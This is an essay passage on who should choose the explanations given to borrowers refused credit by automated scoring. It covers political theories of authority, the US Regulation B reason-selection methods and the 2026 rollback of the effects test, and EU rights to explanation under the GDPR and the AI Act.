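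The demand to know which inputs mattered is harder to meet than Lazar allows, because a list of contributions means little to a citizen who doesn't know the reference population used to calculate them. Lazar does want to know whether engineers chose arbitrarily among equally good models. Applied to explanation methods, the same reasoning would require the lender to disclose its whole explanation specification and the explanations that the obvious alternatives would have produced.

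This account may disappoint a refused borrower. Lazar wants the powerful to be able to explain their decisions when asked, but doesn't require them to explain every one. If people could use explanations to game a system, the company can give those explanations privately to the public's representatives. Lazar suggests that someone subject to a justified decision will often have no valid complaint about how it was reached, although the rest of the community will. A bank might therefore disclose its entire procedure to a legislative committee and tell applicants very little. To protect the individual, Lazar separately demands due process, so that a person who faces an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence.

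Berry (2023) also believes explanation belongs to all citizens. In *Explanatory Publics*, Berry argues for a "social right to explanation" so that people can question the institutions and technologies around them as well as individual decisions.

Lazar argues that private companies must meet these standards if they use AI to govern people. Lazar's examples of corporate power include decisions about creditworthiness, but social media platforms are the clearest examples of companies that govern. Lazar also discusses Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, whose chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness. A firm that supplies scores and ready-made reasons to hundreds of lenders has a similar reach. Lazar's argument applies only weakly to a small lender with many competitors, which lacks that reach.

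### Expertise as a source of authority

Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power. Joseph Raz gave competence a much larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone has authority over people who would probably act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a good tax system helps them do it.

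Raz's test could favour the bank. An applicant has reason to look for a manageable change that would get her an affordable loan. If the bank's software can choose among a hundred counterfactuals better than she can, she does better to leave the choice to the bank. But she also has reason to find out whether the bank broke the law, and she would do badly to rely on the bank for that. The test applies person by person and subject by subject, so the bank could pass it for advice on reapplying but not for evidence of discrimination.

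*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority in politics is supposed to make up for other people's unreliability, so it fails if obeying the expert exposes them to very similar problems. An applicant who doesn't know the model might misjudge which explanation matters, but so might a bank with a stake in the outcome.

Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test confuses good advice with authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the objection, a client may make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions, but doesn't have to answer to the adviser for ignoring them. Raz could reply that deciding for yourself is sometimes more important than deciding well. An applicant might feel that way about choosing which facts about her own refusal to pursue.

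Raz's view also supports a public rule. He thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. No attribution is uniquely correct until someone chooses the reference population. Applicants would benefit if all lenders used the same one, because they could then compare explanations, but a single bank can't arrange that, however expert it is.

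Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose one religion is true, so that its followers know best how people should live. It doesn't follow that they may rule everyone else, because other people can reasonably doubt that they know best. Estlund thinks a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Racists and people who merely want to dominate others don't qualify, but some people who are mistaken do.

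This is a strong answer to the well-meaning bank. An applicant can reasonably doubt that a bank will choose explanations impartially, even if this one is honest. Her doubt means that the bank's expertise isn't enough to give it the authority to choose.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a far better answer than "because there are more of us". That would be a good objection if Estlund relied on numbers, but he doesn't. He notes that flipping a coin would also give everyone an equal chance, and nobody would accept laws made that way. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer and people with very different views can accept that they do.

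So a public body also needs some competence. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* goes much further, arguing that universal suffrage is unjust because people have a right that only competent people hold political power over them. One can reject that conclusion and still think that officials who don't understand reference populations shouldn't prescribe one without expert advice.

Estlund also argues, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), that an authority can exist without people's consent if it would be wrong for them to refuse it. A borrower might be wrong to refuse a public rule that sets a sensible common standard and lets other borrowers compare their treatment, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong to refuse to let a bank choose the evidence about itself.

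### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power should rest on public reasons, roughly those that members of a community could not reasonably reject. Reuben Binns applied this idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), treating a justification as something decision-makers owe the people they decide about.

A bank could use public reason to test its own choices. Nearly everyone could accept the bank leaving out inputs because applicants can easily fake them, but not because they might get the bank sued. The bank that leaves out the immigrant district to avoid feeding a stereotype would probably fail the test despite its decent motive, because the district's residents could reasonably object.

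Lazar thinks justification is not enough, because a good reason for a decision doesn't show how someone reached it or who had the right to make it. Lazar also cares less about whether reasons pass Rawls's test than about whether they are on the public record, where people can object to them. Public reason gives a refused borrower grounds for objecting to a bank's rule, but she can use them only if the bank has published the rule.

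### The same choice by a bank and a public body

Suppose a bank and a public body study the same model and choose the same rule for explaining its decisions, for the same reasons, which both publish. Two applicants have identical records. One gets a letter under the bank's rule, and the other applies to a lender that follows the public body's rule. Their letters are identical, and equally true and useful.

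The twins' positions differ in what could happen next. The bank could drop gender from its explanations next month if a lawsuit looked likely, and only its goodwill would prevent it. The public body would have to change the rule for every lender, and people could see the change. Lazar values this kind of security as well as good treatment. But the security comes from how hard the rule is to change, so a bank could provide some of it by binding itself in a contract, and a regulator under pressure from lenders could weaken its rule.

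The twins could also get different answers if they asked why this rule applies to them. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) argues that people should obey a law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and disobeying it fails to respect that equality. The applicant's twin can get something like that answer, while the bank can tell the applicant only that it made the decision and meant well. Lazar thinks this matters even when the person in charge is wise and kind, and that people have good reason to overthrow a benign dictator just for being a dictator.

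A sceptic would object that an equal say means little to the twin, who has one vote among millions and has probably never heard of the public body. That seems right about a single letter, and it would be odd to tell the applicant that she had suffered a serious wrong when her twin, with the same letter, had not. Equal say matters more for the rule as a whole, because a rule that covers every lender affects far more people, and they can't avoid it by switching lenders.

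The public body also doesn't automatically have the better claim. If officials drew up its standard in secret, it would have the same problem as the litter constables. A credit union is a lender whose customers own it and elect its board. If the bank were a credit union and its members had voted on how it explains refusals, they would have authorised that rule more directly than most citizens authorise anything a financial regulator does. But someone refused both membership and a loan would have had no vote.

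## A government rule for selecting reasons: American credit law

American lenders have worked under a public rule for choosing reasons since 1983. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and expanded in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race and religion. It also entitles refused applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It doesn't specify how to find those reasons when an applicant is refused for scoring too few points.

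From 1979 to 1982 the Federal Reserve Board took public comments on how lenders should select the reasons. The Board was then responsible for writing Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. Lenders asked for wide latitude, but consumer commenters feared that lenders could use it to hide discrimination. As a compromise, the Board issued an interpretation, effective April 1983, that approved two methods and allowed any other that gave much the same results.

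In 1985 the Board incorporated its existing interpretations into an official commentary, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over later changes to Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011 and made only technical changes at the time. Both methods are still in the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026. Following the commentary in good faith protects a lender from civil liability, so lenders have a strong reason to use a method it describes.

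Both methods select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to either.

### One refusal with two lawful main reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors and approves anyone with at least 60 points. The numbers are invented.

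| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | −5 | 32 | −12 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | −12 | 18 | −8 |
| Income | 15 | 14 | +1 | 20 | −5 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | −16 | 70 | −25 |

The applicant's main problem is the length of her credit history when she is compared with people who only just passed, and her payment history when she is compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison. The gaps between her scores and each group's averages are what the linear attribution formula gives when that group is the reference population, so the Board had in effect limited lenders to two reference populations decades before SHAP was published. A lender that compared refused women only with other women would have to show that its results matched those of an approved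 method.

The comparison with people who only just passed is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows how she differs from the borrowers she needs to resemble. But she can't learn from either letter what would be enough for approval. If she made up the 12 points on either length of credit history or payment history, she would have 57 and the lender would still refuse her. The lender doesn't even have to say in which direction she fell short, because the commentary lets it write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

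The choice of method matters less if the letter gives several reasons. The regulation sets no number, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. With two reasons, both methods give payment history and length of credit history, in different orders. With three, only the all-applicants method can add income, because the applicant scored above the near-pass average for income. The choice can still matter for a model with hundreds of inputs, because a small change in the ranking could push an important input off a list of four.

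### What lenders may not leave out

The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. It must name such a factor, for example the age of the applicant's car, even if she won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If one item, such as a bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name that item. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

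A lender also can't just copy the reasons printed beside a credit score. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score they used, but under the commentary these don't count as the reasons for the lender's own decision. A lender that relied on outside information must also disclose that it did so. As PYMNTS noted in November 2026, a borrower refused credit over rental history therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

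The ban on omitting a principal reason is the closest American law comes to a ban on cherry-picking. But lenders can choose the method that determines which reasons are principal, which limits the ban's effect. A lender that didn't want to discuss the length of her credit history could choose the all-applicants method, give payment history as the only reason, and argue that it had omitted no principal reason.

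Lenders also decide how far above the pass mark "slightly above" extends and how to group related inputs. They may calculate the averages either when they build the system or while they use it. Grouping can change which reason comes first. Suppose an applicant loses 5 points for late payments and 3 points each for card balance, card use and number of cards. Late payments come first if the lender lists all four separately, but if it combines the last three as "card debt", that comes first with 9 points.

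The commentary's paragraph on methods does not require a lender to pick its method before seeing the results, or to use the same method for every applicant. The Board could have removed most of this freedom by naming a single comparison group and requiring lenders to commit to it.

Under the rule, lenders may cite only factors the system scored, so they cannot give a SHAP explanation that attributes a decision to a postcode the model does not use. This keeps applicants from being told about things that played no direct part in the decision, but it also withholds a clue to possible discrimination.

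American lenders may not score an applicant's sex or race, although they may score age within limits. The bank whose top-ranked explanation for refusing a woman was that she was not a man would be admitting that it broke the law. In a lawful American system, the important omissions are more likely to involve proxies, such as the rental records the Federal Reserve warned about.

### Applying the rule to machine learning

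Both approved methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In a neural network, the effect of income can depend on debts, employment and hundreds of other inputs, so there may be no separate income score to compare with an average. A lender can imitate the approved methods by calculating SHAP values with barely approved applicants, or all applicants, as the reference population, but it must still decide how to treat missing inputs. It would also struggle to show that its results are "substantially similar" to those of the approved methods, because nobody can run those methods on the same model.

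The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they couldn't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy.

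The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to simply tick the closest reason on the sample forms that come with Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusal. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" would tell the customer very little. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

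Neither circular specified how lenders should choose among accurate, specific explanations, so a bank that had validated five could have sent any of them. But the circulars made it harder for lenders to use a vague label to conceal a surprising reason, and the 2023 circular described refusal letters as a way to identify discrimination as well as educate borrowers.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. This didn't change lenders' formal duties, because the circulars imposed none. Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, and the warning against ticking the closest box comes from the regulation's own notes on its sample forms. The validation requirement now has less support, because the commentary's paragraphs on reasons don't cover post-hoc methods. Anyone who wants a lender to validate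 one has to argue from the general requirement of accuracy.

### Testing the tools lenders use

Testing can partly answer whether lenders can meet these duties with complex models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers ran a set of open-source tools themselves.

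The team built four credit models from the 2009 to 2017 records of a representative sample of American consumers. The simplest was a logistic regression and the most complex was a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Every company explained the same models, so any differences in the explanations had to come from the tools and how the companies used them. Four companies also contributed models of their own.

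The researchers judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. A tool had fidelity if it identified inputs that were related to the model's decisions, and the tools were consistent if they identified the same inputs. A tool was usable if it gave people information they could act on, for example to improve an applicant's chance of approval. The tests covered refusal letters, checks for discrimination and the management of a lender's own risks.

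For each of these three purposes, some tools found relevant information, but no tool or approach did best at all three. Blattner and Spiess concluded that the decisions people make in designing and using the tools matter. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) described the study as grounds for "cautious optimism".

One reason to treat that optimism with some care is that JPMorgan Chase, itself a large lender, helped pay for the project. On the other hand, the tools might do better in ordinary use. The credit bureau that supplied the data hid the names of some inputs, so the companies couldn't apply all the knowledge they would bring to a real client's model.

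The results are evidence against requiring every lender to use the same software. They also suggest a way to give "substantially similar" a testable meaning for neural networks. A regulator could keep a public set of test models, run each proposed method on them, and approve the methods that reliably found the inputs that mattered. The regulator would still have to choose the comparison group itself.

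### What a reason can prove after April 2026

An accurate explanation helps someone contest a refusal only if the facts in it can support a claim. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that makes many such facts much less useful.

Until then, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, also called the effects test, since 1977. Under this doctrine a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. The argument ran roughly as follows:

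1. A neutral practice, such as scoring rental history, harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. Even if it does, the practice is unlawful if the lender could meet the need about as well in a less discriminatory way.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the effects test doesn't apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that a claim under the regulation now requires proof that the lender intentionally treated people differently. Neutral criteria that work as proxies can still count as discrimination, but only if the lender designed or applied them to favour or disadvantage a group. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted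 special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it didn't change the section on refusal letters.

Suppose a lender's letter correctly gives rental history as the main reason for a refusal, and rental history leads the lender to refuse 40% of Black applicants but only 20% of white ones. Before July, the applicant could have learned from the letter which practice to investigate, and the refusal rates would have largely established the first step. Now she also needs evidence of what the lender intended. She won't find it in the letter, because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

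Evidence about how the lender selected its explanation could therefore become more useful. Under the commentary, a lender's stated reason is still no defence if it is a pretext for discrimination. Records showing that a bank had seen an explanation that pointed to a racial proxy, and had sent a blander one, might help to show that it knew about the problem, though they wouldn't prove that it had intended to discriminate when it refused her. The risk of creating such evidence would also give a cautious bank a reason not to generate revealing explanations.

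The regulation still forbids unequal treatment in the explanations themselves. One of the commentary's examples of discrimination is a lender that gives men more comprehensive information than it gives women in a similar situation. Goethals and colleagues imagined a lender that gave practical advice to the applicants it preferred and discouraging advice to the rest. That lender would break this rule if its preference followed sex or race, but someone would have to compare many letters to notice.

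The change also weakens a reason for lenders to look for better models. A shorter paper from the FinRegLab project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describes the search for less discriminatory alternatives as a key part of fair lending requirements. BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that run these searches, say in their lawsuit against the CFPB that they have already lost business as lenders adjust to the rule. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but one would expect such losses if lenders had been paying for the searches mainly to avoid liability.

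### The lawsuits and the remaining routes

BLDS, SolasAI and two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in Washington in May 2026. The main dispute is whether the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics covers the effects of a practice or only the lender's intentions. The CFPB argues that the best reading of the text covers only intentional discrimination and outweighs fifty years of reliance on the older interpretation.

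The plaintiffs reply that the Supreme Court had read almost the same words in employment law to cover discriminatory effects, and that Congress had that approach in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976. They add that Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The failed bills are weaker evidence, since Congress lets most bills die, for many reasons. The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule, including its cost-benefit analysis.

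They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a separate challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

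Someone refused a mortgage can still bring a disparate impact claim, even though the federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on the subject, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such claims. A borrower refused a credit card or car loan has to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or rely on state law. The National Consumer Law Center names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

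These routes are contested too. In September 2026 lenders sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). They argue that it pushes them towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. For now, how far an accurate sentence in a refusal letter supports a claim depends on the state and the type of loan. The same sentence can support a claim about a mortgage but not one about a car loan.

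### How far the rule depends on the government

The Federal Reserve's rule shows that governments can regulate the choice of explanations. It named acceptable comparison groups without prescribing software, and it has remained in place through several changes of government and the arrival of machine learning. The CFPB removed the effects test but left the two methods in place. It is less clear how closely lenders follow them, since Barocas and colleagues couldn't tell in 2019 whether lenders were using them at all.

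The events of 2025 and 2026 support the opposite worry, that the strength of a public standard depends on the officials in charge of it. The CFPB gave the public 32 days to comment on its plan to remove the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

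Enforcement can also reverse direction. The CFPB sued the mortgage company Townstone for discouraging Black applicants and won a $105,000 judgment. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB joined Townstone in asking the court to cancel the judgment. The judge refused and called the administration's account of the original case "unpersuasive", according to National Mortgage News' *Judge rejects CFPB motion to undo redlining settlement*. The case concerned discouragement rather than refusal letters, but it shows that a court can stop an agency from undoing some of its predecessors' work.

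Unlike a bank weakening its own policy, the CFPB at least had to publish its plan, invite comments and defend the change in court. That does little for a borrower whose claim disappeared in July. Companies that want a predictable standard also have reason to dislike such changes. A rule written into the Act itself would be harder for an agency to reverse, but it would also be harder for Congress to update as explanation methods improved.

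State attorneys general and the federal bank regulators also enforce consumer finance law, so one authority can tighten its approach to credit while another relaxes. In November 2026, a week after the Federal Reserve's warning about proxies, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Better Markets said the regulator's guidance on AI ignored the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

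Starting on 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A refused borrower who sees that the bank used her rental history will at least know that the bank could have given it as a reason, even if its letter names something else.

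## European rights to an explanation and who fills in the method

European law gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation but, unlike American credit law, does not specify a method for finding one. This right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the European Union since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to an important decision that a machine makes alone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

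People can't easily contest a decision they don't understand, so Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a company had to explain the individual decision or only describe its system in general. The Court of Justice of the EU answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

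An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain. The firm argued in court that trade secrecy protected it from telling her anything more. It had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and given her a score that suggested very good credit. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had met its duty, although the firm had told CK nothing new.

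CK went back to court, where the judges appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert said it should disclose at least the data it had used about her, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's account. The judges asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

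### What the explanation must contain

The Court ruled that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the process and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" well enough for the person to understand which of their data went into the decision, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

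This protects people from explanations they could never read. But a concise explanation has to leave things out, and the Court left the company to decide what to omit. If the Court had adopted the expert's list, the company would have had very little choice.

The judgment does suggest one explanation that the Vienna court could find sufficient, which is to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, think the judges had counterfactuals in mind. They may be right, but a letter listing how many points each fact took off her score would also fit the wording. The judgment also doesn't help a company with a hundred counterfactuals decide which one to send.

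Suppose the woman with the temporary job had applied to a bank in Vienna. The bank could send her candidate C, because it shows how different data would have changed the result. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the bank used. If the model used her gender, the bank would have to tell her, and she would then have a reason to ask what difference it made. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, adds that people should be able to understand how the company used their data. If the bank's model used a proxy for gender, the letter would name only the proxy.

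The words "actually applied" also mean that a company can't decide by one calculation and explain another. The firm's account of CK pointed to good credit, while its real assessment apparently pointed to bad credit. The Court held that if the two differed, the firm had to explain the difference and how it had reached the real result. A LIME explanation comes from a separate, simpler model, so it is less clear whether it describes the procedure the company actually applied.

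### Who weighs trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see.

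This leaves the usual arguments for secrecy intact but stops the company from judging them itself. But the company still makes the first decision about what to withhold. An applicant who gets a plausible letter has no reason to complain, and without a complaint no authority will look at what the company withheld.

### A German court orders a specific method

According to Bauer and colleagues, the Regional Court of Bayreuth was much more specific in 2025. It ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had carried and what the person's score would have been without it. The order covered every piece of data, so the bureau couldn't leave out an embarrassing one.

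Removing one item at a time can still give a misleading answer. In an invented example, a bureau starts everyone at 100 points and takes off 40 in total if they missed a card payment, a phone bill or both. An applicant who missed both scores 60, and the lender requires 80. Removing either missed payment alone would leave her score at 60. The lender's letter would therefore truthfully state that neither item made a difference, even though missed payments were the whole reason for the refusal.

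SHAP would give each item −20 if the comparison were someone with no missed payments. She would learn from a counterfactual that paying both bills would have got her the loan. Either would help her more than the explanation the court ordered, at least in this case.

"Without" is also ambiguous. The bureau could replace someone's income with the average, mark it as unknown, or train a new model that ignores income, and these methods could produce different scores. A court that wanted to leave the bureau no choice would have to specify the method too.

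Data protection law can make it harder to explain a decision. SHAP's reference population usually consists of other people's records. Bauer and colleagues point out that under the GDPR a company generally has to show that a new use of personal data is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. A lender that trained its model on old customers' records may not be entitled to use those records to explain why it refused a new applicant. Neither court addressed this problem, and Bauer and colleagues read both courts as assuming that such calculations are lawful.

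### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in its 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau Schufa, which treated a credit score as itself a decision when it largely determines the outcome. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as the phone company. The phone company probably had a fixed pass mark, as NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* suggests.

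Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further. It lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes.

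The Act places this duty on the deployer, its term for an organisation that uses an AI system. For a refused borrower, the deployer is normally the bank, even if the bank bought the model from another company. A separate law on consumer credit also gives borrowers a right to an explanation from the lender.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Which decisions | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
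| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the data processing, which may be a credit bureau | Significant decisions that a machine makes alone | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
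| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | Credit assessments that process personal data automatically | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing |

None of these specifies a method. "Main elements" resembles the American "principal reasons", but the Act doesn't specify how a bank should identify the main elements. A bank could describe the system's role by writing that the model produces a score and that staff refuse anyone below 600, without telling the applicant anything about her own score.

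### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU changed the Act's timetable. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postpones three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not in those sections and the amendment doesn't change it, so it has formally applied since August.

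Borrowers probably can't use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that, under the Commission's original proposal, rights such as Article 86 would "not yet have practical effect" because no system would count as high-risk. The final text postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds, although a court could disagree.

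Even after December 2027, many borrowers may have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. A lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. The Act's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same system, so a company that sold its model to one bank before the deadline could keep selling it to others under the exemption. Lenders often retrain their models on newer data, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a significant change. Borrowers without a right under Article 86 would still have their rights under the GDPR.

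### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission also proposed, separately, to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the article as a prohibition on automated decisions with limited exceptions, and objected that the new version would abandon that approach. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first draft compromise left the change out.

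The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing rules remain in force for now.

A proposed change to Article 12, which governs how people request their data, could matter as much to refused borrowers. The civil liberties group Liberties thinks the change would make it harder for people to get the data that companies hold about them. A right to an explanation is of little use if a company can easily refuse the request. Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reports that Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a trade union institute's finding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

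### Who decides in practice

For now the company usually chooses the explanation, because it writes the letter and most people never challenge it. Bauer and colleagues report that the credit bureau Schufa shows consumers a simplified explanation of their score in an app and gives the full details only to data protection authorities. They also say it uses only logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, partly to avoid having to reveal more sophisticated models in court.

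Authorities and courts act when someone complains, and they tend to settle only that person's case. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority banned the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to the legal blog datenschutz notizen. The ban is a strong remedy, but it doesn't set out how other lenders should explain a score. Westphal (2025) reported in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that the Court of Justice will also have to decide how far the rules apply to online shops that score their customers.

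Procedures also differ between countries. In Austria, the data protection authority can examine a company's secrets without showing them to the person who complained. According to Bauer and colleagues, German claimants have to go to the civil courts, which can keep a secret from outsiders but not from the claimant. Bauer and colleagues add that judges and officials often lack the expertise to tell whether attributions or counterfactuals explain a model adequately. An authority without that expertise will probably accept any reasonable-looking explanation the company sends.

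Bauer and colleagues propose a public agency that would hold lenders' models and training data and explain decisions to applicants itself. Each applicant would get a report that could combine attributions with counterfactuals. The agency would have no sales to protect, and it could treat every lender's customers the same way. Bauer and colleagues accept that it might be slow and lack expertise, and it would need very secure computers, since it would hold the country's credit models in one place. It would still have to choose a reference population and decide which counterfactuals to include. A private company could do the same work for a fee, but it would have a conflict of interest if lenders paid.

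### The role of technical standards

Technical standards could eventually settle some of these details. The Commission has asked European standards organisations, whose expert committees write technical rules for industry, to write standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. Following a standard is voluntary, but the law presumes that a company which follows an officially recognised one meets the requirements it covers. Most companies would therefore have a good reason to follow it even if another method were better.

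The European Commission first requested the standards in 2023, and three years later the EU gave their lateness as one of its reasons for postponing the rules. The Commission had originally wanted the rules to start once standards and other guidance were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest. Under that plan, delays in a technical committee could have postponed people's legal rights. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

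These standards may help refused borrowers less than one would expect, because they are mainly for companies that build high-risk systems, while Article 86 concerns what the bank tells the applicant. They could still influence those explanations indirectly, since a bank that buys a scoring system can easily explain only what the software shows it. If a standard led vendors to supply SHAP values with a default comparison group, many banks would probably never consider a different group.

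There is a clear risk of capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company that sells scoring software has good reason to pay an employee to attend years of committee meetings, while a debt advice charity can seldom afford to. The committee would also need people who understand scoring models, and many of them work for lenders and their suppliers. A standard wouldn't necessarily favour industry, but a committee could easily treat the choice of a comparison group as a technical detail and never ask which borrowers it affects.

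### Whether a common method would be better

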